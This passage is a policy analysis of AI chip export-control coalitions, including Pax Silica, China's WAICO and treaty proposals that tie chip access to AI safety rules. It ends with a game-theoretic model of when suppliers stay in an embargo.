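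The zone has met opposition in the Philippines. Indigenous groups joined a protest caravan in September, and Senator Raffy Tulfo called for an inquiry into whether existing law can adequately regulate the project. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. defends the zone as a source of jobs, investment and training.

### The AI Opportunity Statement

Around the June summit, 35 countries signed a separate text on AI policy, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It is the clearest guide to the grouping's priorities. The signatories support regulation that favours innovation and investment. They plan to cooperate on energy, minerals, skilled labour and semiconductors, and to explore joint exports of AI technology to partner countries. They also want to help venture capital cross borders, encourage investment in data centres and "expand access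 to AI compute".

The statement repeatedly uses "trusted" but does not define it. It does not mention export controls, limits on who may buy chips, or safety conditions for using them. Helberg said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National.

That same month, the US Commerce Department made the AI company Anthropic disable access to its two newest models for every foreign national, including citizens of all the other signatory countries. A State Department representative told The National that American dominance in technology and the protection of critical technologies were compatible, and that the coalition rested on that understanding. But Washington alone decided to restrict the models, and its Pax Silica partners had no procedure for reviewing or challenging the decision.

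### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten members signed a second text, more focused on security, called the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. The signers did not include the Netherlands, home of ASML, or Taiwan, home of TSMC. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Helberg expected the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to sign a week later. By early December there was no clear sign that they had.

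The full text, published by Tulsa Today, consists mainly of two definitions. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials, knowledge and components that are essential to the supply chains for "super intelligence", together with the means of producing them. To qualify, a technology must also be dangerous in the wrong hands, in one of two ways:

- its theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by "hostile actors" would give them a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage over the signatories
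- its unauthorised transfer or misuse could pose significant risks to the signatories' economic and national security

This is broader than a conventional control list because it covers know-how and chipmaking tools as well as chips, and counts economic leverage as a harm alongside military advantage. It is also much less precise. An exporter can tell from a data sheet whether a chip exceeds the US performance threshold, but would have to guess whether a sale gives someone undue leverage.

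Smuggled Nvidia chips clearly fall under the definition if they help a hostile military. Licensed sales are harder to judge. The United States allows some H200s to go to China, so those transfers are authorised. But the wording about acquisition by hostile actors is not limited to illegal acquisition, so a strict reader could object to the H200 policy, or to Dutch licences for immersion lithography machines, on the same grounds as to smuggling. The declaration does not say who counts as hostile or give anyone the authority to decide.

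The other definition, of critical infrastructure, covers physical and digital systems that support the supply chain and whose disruption or hostile control would cause significant harm. It lists ports, terminals, and transport, communications and logistics networks, along with the energy and computer systems these depend on and the digital platforms that coordinate them. Exposure of data flowing through such systems also counts as a harm, which would apply to a port whose foreign-owned software recorded every shipment of AI servers.

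Data centres are not on the list, although the 2025 declaration mentions them. The list is illustrative, so the definition could include them. But the text does not address the sale of computing power to Chinese companies through data centres abroad. The US Commerce Department acted on its own to restrict such sales within a day of the declaration's release, according to The Standard.

The signatories resolve to set up working groups but do not say which. The State Department's introduction to the text proposes five, on:

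- policies that favour innovation
- the adoption of AI in key sectors
- cooperation across the supply chain
- "safe harbors" and supply-chain security hubs
- security and resilience

Only the last two are mainly about protection, and the hubs also have a commercial purpose. Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* describes them as meant to attract investment in AI-related industries.

Mint reports, citing the Financial Times, that the signatories intend to draw up a joint list of critical technologies covering chip design, chipmaking tools, minerals and logistics. Such a list would be Pax Silica's first real step towards common controls, but the declaration does not mention one and sets no date for any of the work.

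It also does not specify what a government must do once it considers a technology sensitive. The signatories do not promise to require a licence, to refuse sales that another member has refused, or to stop their companies from backfilling. It provides for no inspections, penalties or dispute settlement. As in 2025, the signatories speak of cooperating to enforce their own separate policies.

The participants did not agree on a name for the technology. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, and a footnote explains that for some participants it means "artificial intelligence".

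### Assessments of the grouping

The Atlantic Council divides American policy on technology supply chains into a "protect" track of export controls and investment restrictions and a "promote" track that builds supply networks with partners. Pax Silica belongs mostly to the promote track. Its members have produced declarations, a planned fund, a cargo pilot and an industrial zone, while every binding limit on AI chips still comes from national law. The San Francisco Declaration could move the group towards the protect track, but only if the working groups agree on measures and governments adopt them.

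The Atlantic Council nevertheless sees some advantages in Pax Silica over earlier efforts. Washington chose the early members for what they could contribute, such as Japanese and South Korean manufacturing, Australian minerals, and energy and capital from the Gulf. It also covers all of these in one initiative, so a country is less likely to be a favoured partner for minerals and a second-class one for chips. Because Pax Silica aims to build an economic order as well as deny technology to China, governments can join without giving up trade with Beijing. The Atlantic Council wants members to add a fund for processing minerals where they are mined, easier movement of skilled workers, and common standards for AI products.

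*Pax Silica*, from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, is more sceptical. It calls the 2025 declaration a political signal that introduced no new chip policies and gave a grander name to what the United States was already doing. It takes the signal to mean that allies will share in the most advanced technology, while other countries will remain customers on American terms and come second in a crisis. The declarations support the claim about allies better than the claim about other countries, since they offer access to trusted partners but do not promise anyone priority in a shortage.

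The institute also expected the group to concentrate on countries with the most advanced capabilities, and cited India's exclusion as evidence. India signed soon afterwards, followed by states such as Panama and Kazakhstan that supply no important step in chipmaking. A larger group can offer more minerals, ports and markets, but it makes common export controls harder to negotiate. The San Francisco Declaration partly avoids this problem by starting with ten signers, but it leaves out two main producing states.

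Other critics object to the people and interests behind the project. Gil Duran, a journalist quoted by Mother Jones, calls Pax Silica a "brand name for AI colonialism and imperialism". The magazine reports that Helberg was a paid adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a data company, until 2025, and has ties to several venture capital firms. The companies that will operate in the Philippine zone are still unnamed, so these ties do not establish that Palantir or the venture capital firms will benefit. Helberg has been open about the commercial purpose, saying on a podcast that his department's job was to remove obstacles so that American venture capital could flow into strategic places.

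### China's objections and WAICO

Neither declaration names China, and the State Department said at the launch that the initiative was not meant to isolate any one country. Chinese officials do not accept this. VOA reports that Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, responded to the San Francisco Declaration by saying that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings and dividing countries along ideological lines. When India joined in February, the state newspaper Global Times said the aim was to cut China out of the semiconductor supply chain, and that this would disrupt global supplies and raise chip prices.

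American officials have given China grounds for suspicion. Helberg told reporters in December 2025 that he wanted a competitive edge that "no adversary or competitor" could overcome. But the Pax Silica declarations do not require any member to stop a sale, so the charge that Pax Silica cuts China off has so far been truer of US export controls than of the declarations.

On 16 July 2026 China launched its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. According to The Standard, it began with 29 members and soon had 37, mostly developing countries, along with Russia. Its slogan is "AI for All", and it promotes AI governance in which Western technology companies would not have a monopoly.

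The Standard's reporting shows that the two groups are loose, although it compares them to NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups. Within days of signing the San Francisco Declaration, Australia agreed to hold talks with China on AI safety and governance, and Singapore discussed cooperation on AI in healthcare and manufacturing. VOA reports that the United States and China were also discussing ways to warn each other of serious AI incidents, although their emergency mechanism was not yet working.

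The Standard names none of the five main producing states as a WAICO member, so the organisation cannot control the supply of advanced chips. Its membership could still complicate American enforcement. Malaysia belongs to WAICO but not to Pax Silica. American toolmakers have moved production there, and Chinese companies rent AI chips in its data centres.

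## Proposals to tie chip access to AI safety rules

Pax Silica offers its members AI technology without setting safety conditions on its use. Three older proposals would set such conditions. Chips for Peace and the Secure Chips Agreement would start with the United States and its allies, which would supply advanced chips only to countries that regulate AI to a common standard. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, would have the United States and China jointly halt the training of more powerful AI and track nearly every AI chip. No government has adopted any of the three.

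### Chips for Peace

The name recalls "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology under international control. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, suggests a similar exchange for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who once worked at OpenAI, worries mainly that such systems could help someone build a biological weapon, or that people could lose control of systems that act on their own. Member states would make three commitments:

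- **Safety regulation.** Members would hold frontier developers to common standards aimed only at global catastrophes. Developers would test models for dangerous capabilities before release, and models without any would fall outside the agreement.
- **Benefit-sharing.** The states that gain most from AI would pay for programmes in other member states, especially poorer ones. These could choose among cheap access to AI models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash.
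- **Non-proliferation.** Members would keep high-risk systems from non-members through export controls on chips and chipmaking tools, and perhaps on cloud computing and model weights. They would also require developers to protect their models against theft.

The commitments depend on one another. A government that regulates its AI companies may fear losing business to a country with looser rules, but export controls reduce that risk because that country cannot get the chips. Benefit-sharing compensates members for the cost of regulation and export controls, and gives countries without a chip industry a reason to join. Regulation makes sharing safer because recipients have to follow the same rules.

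Benefit-sharing could also undermine the package. O'Keefe warns that a member could accept chips or model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. Remote access to a model avoids this because the provider can withdraw it, but it leaves the recipient more dependent on foreign suppliers.

O'Keefe doubts that governments would let an international body regulate their AI companies directly. Members would instead negotiate standards and write them into national law, as governments do with the money-laundering rules of the Financial Action Task Force. Experts from a central organisation would inspect members, members would assess one another, and the most powerful ones would also use their intelligence services. The group could expel a state that broke the rules and cut off its supply of chips. At first the group might look much like a new CoCom, with procedures to restrain its strongest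 members from acting alone.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (2024) describes a similar exchange in more detail. He proposes two institutions modelled on nuclear ones. An International AI Agency would set safety standards and monitor compliance, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear power. The Secure Chips Agreement would support the agency by controlling chip exports.

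The Secure Chips Agreement is modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. Under Article III of the NPT, members may export nuclear material, or equipment for processing it, to a state without nuclear weapons only if the material comes under IAEA safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection. Members of the chip agreement would likewise refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that did not comply with the AI agency's safeguards.

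Belfield divides the work into four phases:

1. **Registry.** Every advanced AI chip gets a unique identity, and companies report each transfer. Belfield thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start with.
2. **Chain of custody.** Records show who is responsible for each chip, so if one goes missing, the last recorded holder is answerable. Inspectors check factories, sellers and data centres at random. They do not have to count every chip, because a frontier training run needs so many that a sample would probably expose a large diversion.
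3. **On-chip features.** Members require manufacturers to build in security functions that make chips harder to divert or misuse.
4. **Withholding.** Members stop supplying large quantities of advanced chips to states outside the agency's safeguards.

The third phase would build enforcement of the agreement into the chips themselves. Chips could confirm their location, and limits on networking could stop a buyer from linking them into a cluster large enough to train a frontier model. With remote enforcement, a chip would slow down or stop unless its digital certificate was regularly renewed. Under multiparty control, the chips for a large training run would start only after several parties had approved the run cryptographically.

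Governments could begin the first three phases without committing to the fourth, because a registry and secure chips would also help them enforce existing export controls. The Chip Security Act would introduce some of these measures. The agency would probably take much longer. Belfield notes that the IAEA did not agree on its inspection model until the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding.

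### One buyer's application

Suppose Norland, an imaginary country with cheap electricity and no chip industry, wants 100,000 of the newest AI chips for a national data centre. Under the full agreement, it would first have to join the agency and pass a law on frontier AI. Belfield expects such laws to require developers to submit a risk assessment before a frontier training run, protect their model weights, report how they use large data centres and let outsiders test models before release. Norland would also have to add its existing advanced chips to the registry.

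The agency would then check whether Norland's regulator had done its job. Inspectors might compare the safety reports companies had promised with those they published, and check a sample of chips against the registry. If the agency certified Norland, members could approve the export, and the chips would arrive with the required security features.

Certification would not be permanent. If Norland later allowed a secret training run, members could refuse to sell it the next generation of chips. If its existing chips needed renewed certificates, members could also let the certificates lapse.

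Now suppose Norland has passed the law but given its regulator no staff and no right to enter data centres. The agency refuses certification, so members block the order. Norland can still buy ordinary chips and small numbers of advanced ones. Belfield and his co-authors estimated in an earlier paper that these advanced chips make up less than one in 400,000 of all chips. Norland can also hire inspectors, change its law and apply again.

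Belfield does not specify how big a "large" order is. Norland could stay below the threshold by splitting its purchases among shell companies, as critics feared buyers would do under the AI Diffusion Rule. Belfield also does not say what happens when a member wants to sell despite the agency's findings. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their exports of nuclear goods, faced that problem in 2008. At Washington's urging, it exempted India from its usual condition that a buyer accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities, although India had never joined the NPT. A rich or strategically important buyer of AI chips might win a similar exception.

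### The MIRI draft agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) argue that nobody knows how to control an AI far more capable than humans, and that building one could kill everyone. They do not believe better regulation would make frontier AI safe enough, so their draft agreement would stop the training of more powerful systems, perhaps for decades, while letting people keep using existing ones.

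The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, on-site approval by American and Chinese inspectors, approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
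| Further training of models older than the agreement | Prohibited above 10²³ FLOP |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the maximum.

To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Connected chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that, running at half their theoretical speed on 8-bit numbers, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The owner of a small undeclared cluster could therefore train a small model, but training a prohibited one would take years. The US limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies is nearly 50 times as high.

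Each member would have 120 days to find its clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of them. It would then update the register at least every 90 days. It would have to announce any transfer of AI chips 14 days ahead and wait for approval from the agreement's technical body. Monitoring of new chips would begin in the factories that make the processors and high-bandwidth memory, and continue through packaging and assembly until the chips reached a declared data centre. A plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop producing AI chips.

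The rules on transfers are stricter for chipmaking tools than for chips.

| Goods | To another member | To a non-member |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval, with tracking | Presumption of denial |
| Tools for making AI chips | No presumption of approval; the United States and China must both agree | Presumption of denial |
| Other chips of 28 nanometres or newer, and tools for making them | No restriction | Only with authorisation and tracking |

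Scher and colleagues explain that an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can produce chips for many. A country could join the agreement, buy the tools, build its own chip industry and then withdraw. China's stock of legally bought immersion lithography machines shows that this concern is realistic. The agreement's governing council could also cap the world's annual production of AI chips, so that no member could build up enough to race ahead after leaving.

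That council would initially consist of the United States and China, and it could act only if both agreed. ASML would therefore need both countries' consent to sell a South Korean factory a machine for making AI chips. The Netherlands and South Korea would have no vote unless the council admitted them. Scher and colleagues say it could later include states with particular leverage over AI development, a criterion that would presumably favour the other producing states. For Taiwan, they suggest copying its nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement that also involves the United States.

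Limits on computing power would not be enough by themselves, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁴ FLOP when the agreement began would need less than 10²² about four years later, and anyone could train it without approval. The draft agreement therefore also bans research that would make AI training more efficient, which is probably its most controversial provision.

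### Chips compared with uranium

All three proposals borrow from nuclear arms control, and Belfield makes the comparison most fully. Enriched uranium and advanced AI chips are both expensive, difficult to make and essential to a dangerous technology, and large facilities for using them are hard to hide. Chips may be easier to control where they are made. According to Belfield, each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in AI chip production have between one and three.

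O'Keefe, who uses the comparison more loosely, points out that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. There is also less physical difference between safe and dangerous uses of chips. Reactor fuel is normally enriched too little for a bomb, and enriching it further would require special equipment that inspectors look for. A data centre could use the same chips to answer customers' questions one day and start training a prohibited model the next.

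Some on-chip and network controls are meant to create a physical difference, which chips otherwise lack, between training AI models and running them. Scher and Thiergart find one method especially promising: connecting a group of chips, perhaps 128, to each other by fast links but to the outside world only by slow ones. The slow links could carry the text of questions and answers, but not the far larger volume of data that groups of chips exchange while training a big model together. The method needs only small changes to existing technology, but inspectors would have to check that nobody had added a faster cable.

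Controls inside the chip are less mature. A chip proves its identity with a secret cryptographic key, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that controls able to resist covert tampering by a capable government would take two to five years to develop. They think engineers could then add them to existing chips within one or two years, if governments had already located those chips. Their draft therefore starts with inspectors and cameras. Inspectors can start work as soon as a country admits them, but many governments and companies would find them much more intrusive than a signal from a chip.

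The comparison with uranium is weakest in how requirements change over time. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes little from year to year, whereas the computing power needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if developers came to depend less on huge amounts of computing power. An agency could lower its thresholds every year, but it would then have to inspect more and smaller data centres.

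### Whether old chips matter

Belfield's scheme depends on buyers returning for new chips. He argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because they become outdated within years or even months, so a country that loses access would soon be unable to compete at the frontier. MIRI similarly argues in a post that countries outside its agreement could not easily replace their chips as they gradually broke down or became obsolete.

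This is a good argument about commercial competition. A cloud company with five-year-old chips would struggle against rivals whose newer chips did the same work for much less money and electricity, so a country like Norland would take the threat of losing future supplies seriously.

The argument is weaker for safety, because a chip does not become less capable when a better one exists, and a government that wanted a dangerous model badly enough could accept high costs. A stock of 10,000 H100s would pass the prohibited threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day, on the assumptions that Scher and colleagues use for 16. Scher and colleagues reject monitoring only new chips because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Their draft would therefore have police and intelligence agencies search for existing clusters, using sales records, electricity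 consumption and informants. Belfield's registry would be much less intrusive, but it might miss chips sold before it began.

### How many states it takes

According to Belfield, only a small group needs to participate actively in the agreement, because the companies that matter are in the five main producing states. This is probably right for refusing to supply chips. The United States could even impose the basic condition alone under the foreign direct product rule.

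Checking how buyers use their chips would require many more participants, because each country with a large data centre would need a working regulator and would have to admit inspectors. Even the registry would now need more than Belfield's six companies, which do not include specialised cloud companies, server assemblers or Huawei.

MIRI sets a higher standard because it believes that a single superintelligence built anywhere could be fatal. Critics of its draft object that reckless countries would overtake the cautious ones that stopped. MIRI replies that a coalition controlling chips, factories and cloud access could slow outsiders and detect their projects even if some countries did not join. However, countries that already have many AI chips would have to join, and the founders would pressure those that refused. Members would get access to shared computing clusters and help paying for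 monitoring. Outsiders would face bans on their AI services, trade restrictions and, if they came close to building superintelligence, cyberattacks or the seizure of their hardware.

MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as precedents for this kind of pressure. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions, so its case also shows the limits of such pressure. Scher and colleagues accept that one such failure could be catastrophic with superintelligence, which is why their draft allows forceful action earlier.

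### Fairness to buyers

Critics have long complained that the NPT divides the world into states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not. Belfield expects the same complaint about chips, and names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large buyers that might resent new conditions. He mainly responds that critics should compare his scheme with the existing export controls, which he expected to affect the whole world for the foreseeable future. Under his agreement, buyers would at least know what they had to do to gain access.

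That answer is less convincing now that the United States has abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule. Many buyers can get advanced chips without regulating frontier AI, so they would see the Secure Chips Agreement as a new burden.

Chips for Peace is a better approach because it would offer buyers benefits in return for accepting the burden of safety rules. O'Keefe wants recipient countries to help design the benefits package from the start, and accepts that the package would have to be generous to compete with Chinese technology that comes with fewer conditions. That competition has since become more organised through WAICO, most of whose members are developing countries.

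Richer members might be harder to persuade. JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a commentary from a Harvard law journal, supports Chips for Peace but asks what the United States would gain by sharing its best technology with countries that contribute little in return and might use it against American interests. It answers that China could otherwise make the offer first and build its own coalition. That argument may persuade a government that sees AI as a contest for influence, but such a government would also be tempted to overlook safety failures in a country it wanted on its side.

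### Who checks the producing states

The NPT is a discouraging model because it does not oblige the five recognised nuclear powers to accept the safeguards it requires of other members. The two allied proposals are fairer as written. O'Keefe would apply the safety standards to every member, and Belfield's proposed agency would monitor frontier AI wherever companies develop it, which is currently mainly in the United States.

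A buyer that breaks the rules can lose its chips, but it is difficult to expel the United States, which designs most of them. In theory the other producing states could respond by withholding ASML's machines or TSMC's manufacturing. Belfield considers whether allies could use this leverage to win a place in an American AI project. He notes that East Asian governments rely on the United States for their defence and doubts that they could do without its protection. They would probably be just as reluctant to use their leverage over a breach of safety rules.

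O'Keefe concedes that his scheme works best if private companies develop frontier AI and governments regulate them in good faith. A government that saw AI as vital to its security might regulate its leading companies leniently or develop its own systems, which it would be less willing to open to inspection. He suggests peer reviews and inspections, but offers no penalty that would clearly be effective against the United States.

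The MIRI draft deals with this better because it has two rivals check each other. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve a monitored training run in writing, and each government would keep using its own intelligence services to watch the other. Neither government would have to trust the other or an international agency. Smaller members would have much less protection. A Dutch university that wanted to train a model with 10²³ FLOP would need permission from both powers, while the Dutch government would have no say over training runs in either country.

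### Whether China must be inside

O'Keefe leaves open whether Chips for Peace should admit China. He would build the group around democracies, but he warns that it would be much weaker without China if China developed an independent chip industry. For the same reason, JOLT Digest argues that the group should include any country that might become technologically independent, even if the members do not fully share that country's outlook.

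Belfield thinks China would probably stay outside his agency at first because of general hostility between China and the United States, Chinese anger about export controls, and Western fear of espionage. He denies that this would make his agreement more hostile than present policy, since China could regain access to chips by proving that it followed the rules. But American allies would write those rules and run the agency that judged compliance. China would also have to believe that Washington would sell it the chips after years of controls intended to hold back its industry.

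Access to chips may not be a large enough reward for following AI safety rules. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, the Chinese government has avoided Nvidia's H200 in order to develop its own industry.

MIRI considers China's membership essential. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without binding anyone else, another competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Their draft offers China a share of control over the whole system and assurance that the United States is not secretly building superintelligence. Neither offer depends on China wanting American chips. The plan would be difficult to adopt because the United States would have to give up its lead. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this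 and say that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree.

### Chip controls and the 2026 pacing debate

In 2026 the debate moved from research papers to the heads of AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading American developer, called for companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries coordinate their pace with government support, and that democracies then seek agreements with authoritarian states. He considers stopping development neither feasible nor desirable.

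Chip controls serve a different purpose in this plan than in the three treaty designs. NDTV reports that Amodei asked governments not to sell advanced chips to China, to act against smuggling and to keep a lead "as large as possible", because democratic countries can slow down only as far as their lead allows. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time well, but a six-month lead would not allow a delay that long. Anthropic argues that tighter chip controls and action against the unauthorised copying of American models might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Access to chips would thus depend on the buyer's country, and a Chinese company could not gain it by following safety rules.

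In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues take a similar approach but are less sure that pacing is worth its drawbacks. They want the United States to extend its lead over China to gain time and strengthen its negotiating position. They also recommend developing verification technology now, so that governments that distrust each other could make an agreement if they later wanted one. Most of the verification methods that Scher and Thiergart examined need years of research, so starting now may be the most useful step available, whichever proposal turns out to be right.

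Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still wants the United States to seek safety cooperation with China "while also holding the line on export controls". These two aims are in tension. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Global Times calling the original proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude it from global governance. President Trump also rejected a slowdown, because he wants to keep the American lead. The two governments' planned hotline for AI incidents would require much less of either side than a limit on training.

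Other countries have had little part in the discussion. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, asks whether the rest of the world will have any say if Washington and Beijing set the pace. The question applies even to the Netherlands and Japan, whose controls on chipmaking tools help preserve the lead that Amodei wants to use for safety work.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) argues that China will never accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use "the threat of throttling" to obtain a mutual one. If chip controls are part of that threat, Washington must be able to lift them once China agrees. The MATCH Act would make this harder by writing some of the controls into law.

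## What the cases have in common and where they differ

CoCom is the only one of the seven cases in which states could veto one another's sales. In the other six, each government made its own licensing decisions, the US government decided for everyone, or the members agreed on no export controls.

| | CoCom, then Wassenaar | 1986 US-Japan agreement | Tool controls since 2019 | MATCH Act | US rules on AI chips | Chip 4, then Pax Silica | AI safety proposals |
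|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | United States and up to 16 allies; Wassenaar has 42 states, including Russia | United States, Japan | United States, Netherlands, Japan | United States, pressing toolmaking allies to follow | United States alone | Four states invited; later about 26 signatories | US allies first, or the United States and China |
| Aim | Deny communist states military technology; Wassenaar names no target | End dumping, open Japan's market | Keep China from making advanced chips | Close gaps between allied controls | Limit China's computing power | Secure supplies, attract investment | Make AI development safer |
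| Object controlled | Weapons and listed civilian goods | Memory prices, share of Japan's market | Chipmaking tools | Tools and their servicing | AI chips, including rented ones | None so far | AI chips, large training runs |
| Legal force | No treaty; national laws | Agreement between governments, with a secret letter | Unpublished understanding; national laws | US statute, if Congress passes it | US regulations with worldwide reach | Non-binding declarations | Treaty, or common standards in national law |
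| Decision rule | Unanimity on lists; CoCom also allowed vetoes of sensitive sales | Negotiation between two governments | Each state licenses alone | US officials judge whether allied rules match | BIS decides | No joint decisions on exports | Varies; in MIRI's draft both powers must agree |
| Enforcement | National customs and police | Pressure from Japan's trade ministry, US tariffs | National licensing offices | US law applied to foreign firms | US licences and penalties | None | Inspections, loss of chip supplies |
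| How costs were shared | US aid in the 1950s, little later | Chip buyers paid | No compensation | Largely on allied toolmakers | Unevenly, with heavier duties on foreign firms | A planned investment fund | Benefit-sharing in Chips for Peace |
| Result | Probably slowed Soviet computing; Russia has blocked new Wassenaar controls since 2022 | Dearer memory; South Korean firms gained | No known EUV sale to China, but hundreds of DUV machines | Not yet law on 5 December 2026 | Frequent changes; smuggling and rentals | Projects, but no common controls | None adopted |

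Export limits have bound companies only through national law. Even *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes worldwide limits on AI chip sales, would have countries agree on shared lists and leave licences to national agencies, as Wassenaar does. The weakness of this approach is that the rules differ from country to country. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that circumvention tends to happen in the gaps between jurisdictions.

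Few of the arrangements did much to share costs. Under the 1986 agreement, companies that held back output got a higher price for what they still sold. Under an embargo, companies in the member states lose the customer without that compensation, and any gain in security does not add to their earnings.

### When a supplier stays in the group

A government that agrees to withhold a product gives up sales, and those sales become more valuable to it as its partners withhold theirs. It has reason to stay in the group as long as

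S + T − L ≥ G

where every term is measured against unrestricted trade:

- S is what the state gains in security if the group holds together.
- T is any compensation it receives.
- L is the profit its companies lose, plus the cost of any retaliation.
- G is what the state would have if it sold while the others abstained, counting both the extra profit and any security benefit that remained.

Producing states should account for retaliation because the target also has goods to withhold. *Export Controls Game* (Yea, 2024) models the chip dispute as one in which China responds to American controls by restricting raw materials, and each side weighs security against economic benefit.

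The losses can differ widely between members. *The Impact of US Export Controls on Korean Semiconductor Exports* (Kim and Cho, 2024) found that South Korea's chip exports fell significantly after the American rules of October 2022, although South Korea had not written those rules. Memory makers were in a slump at the time, so the controls may not account for the whole fall.

L also grows as the target list gets longer. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* reports that the United States added about 10 Chinese companies a year to its Entity List from 2014 to 2018, then 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024. An ally that agreed to match the list in 2018 would have given up far fewer customers than one that agreed to match it in 2024.

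### Three toolmaking states

In a hypothetical example, companies in three states, A, B and C, sell chipmaking tools to the same country. The buyer spends $3 billion a year in each state, and each state's companies make $1 billion in profit from it. Each government thinks that keeping the buyer from making advanced chips is worth $1.6 billion a year. If all three states stop selling, each is $0.6 billion a year better off than under unrestricted trade.

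Suppose first that the tools are interchangeable, like three brands of the same etching machine. If C keeps selling while A and B stop, C can take the whole $9 billion market and increase its profit by $2 billion. The embargo then no longer protects anyone, because the buyer gets every machine it wants.

Now suppose A makes the only lithography machines, B the only etching machines and C the only inspection machines, and a chip factory needs all three. If C sells while A and B abstain, the factory still cannot make chips, so the buyer orders nothing from C. C therefore loses its $1 billion whether or not it abstains.

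| C's position, $ billion a year compared with unrestricted trade | Tools are interchangeable | Each tool is indispensable |
|---|---|---|
| **C abstains with A and B** | | |
| Change in profit | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Security gain | +1.6 | +1.6 |
| Total | **+0.6** | **+0.6** |
| **C sells while A and B abstain** | | |
| Change in profit | +2.0 | −1.0 |
| Security gain that remains | 0 | +1.6 |
| Total | **+2.0** | **+0.6** |

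If the tools are interchangeable, C would need another $1.4 billion a year to make staying in the embargo worthwhile. A and B have the same incentive to leave. Each of the three must end up with at least $2 billion to stay, or $6 billion in all, but the embargo is worth only $1.8 billion to them together. So no system of payments among them can hold the group together, even though all three prefer the embargo to unrestricted trade.

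One member can afford to pay the others to keep the embargo if it values the embargo much more than they do. If A valued it at $6 billion, A could pay B and C $1.4 billion each and still be $2.2 billion better off, slightly more than it would gain by selling. The United States was in roughly this position in CoCom's early years, when it could make aid depend on cooperation.

C would be tempted to keep selling even if it could not expand its production. If it kept its existing $3 billion in sales while A and B abstained, the buyer would get a third of the tools it wanted. If the security benefit fell in proportion, C would still get about $1.1 billion of it without losing any sales, which is better than the $0.6 billion it gets by abstaining.

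Such a group can hold together if each member expects that the others would discover its sales and start selling again. If C takes the whole market and A and B discover this after a year, C gains $2 billion once. By staying in the group, it would have gained $0.6 billion every year and been ahead by the fourth. If discovery takes three years, C gains $6 billion, which it would need ten years in the group to match. CoCom's exchange of information, and the failures of that exchange, therefore mattered a great deal. Toshiba Machine made its first illegal sale in 1981, but the public did not learn of the scheme until 1987.

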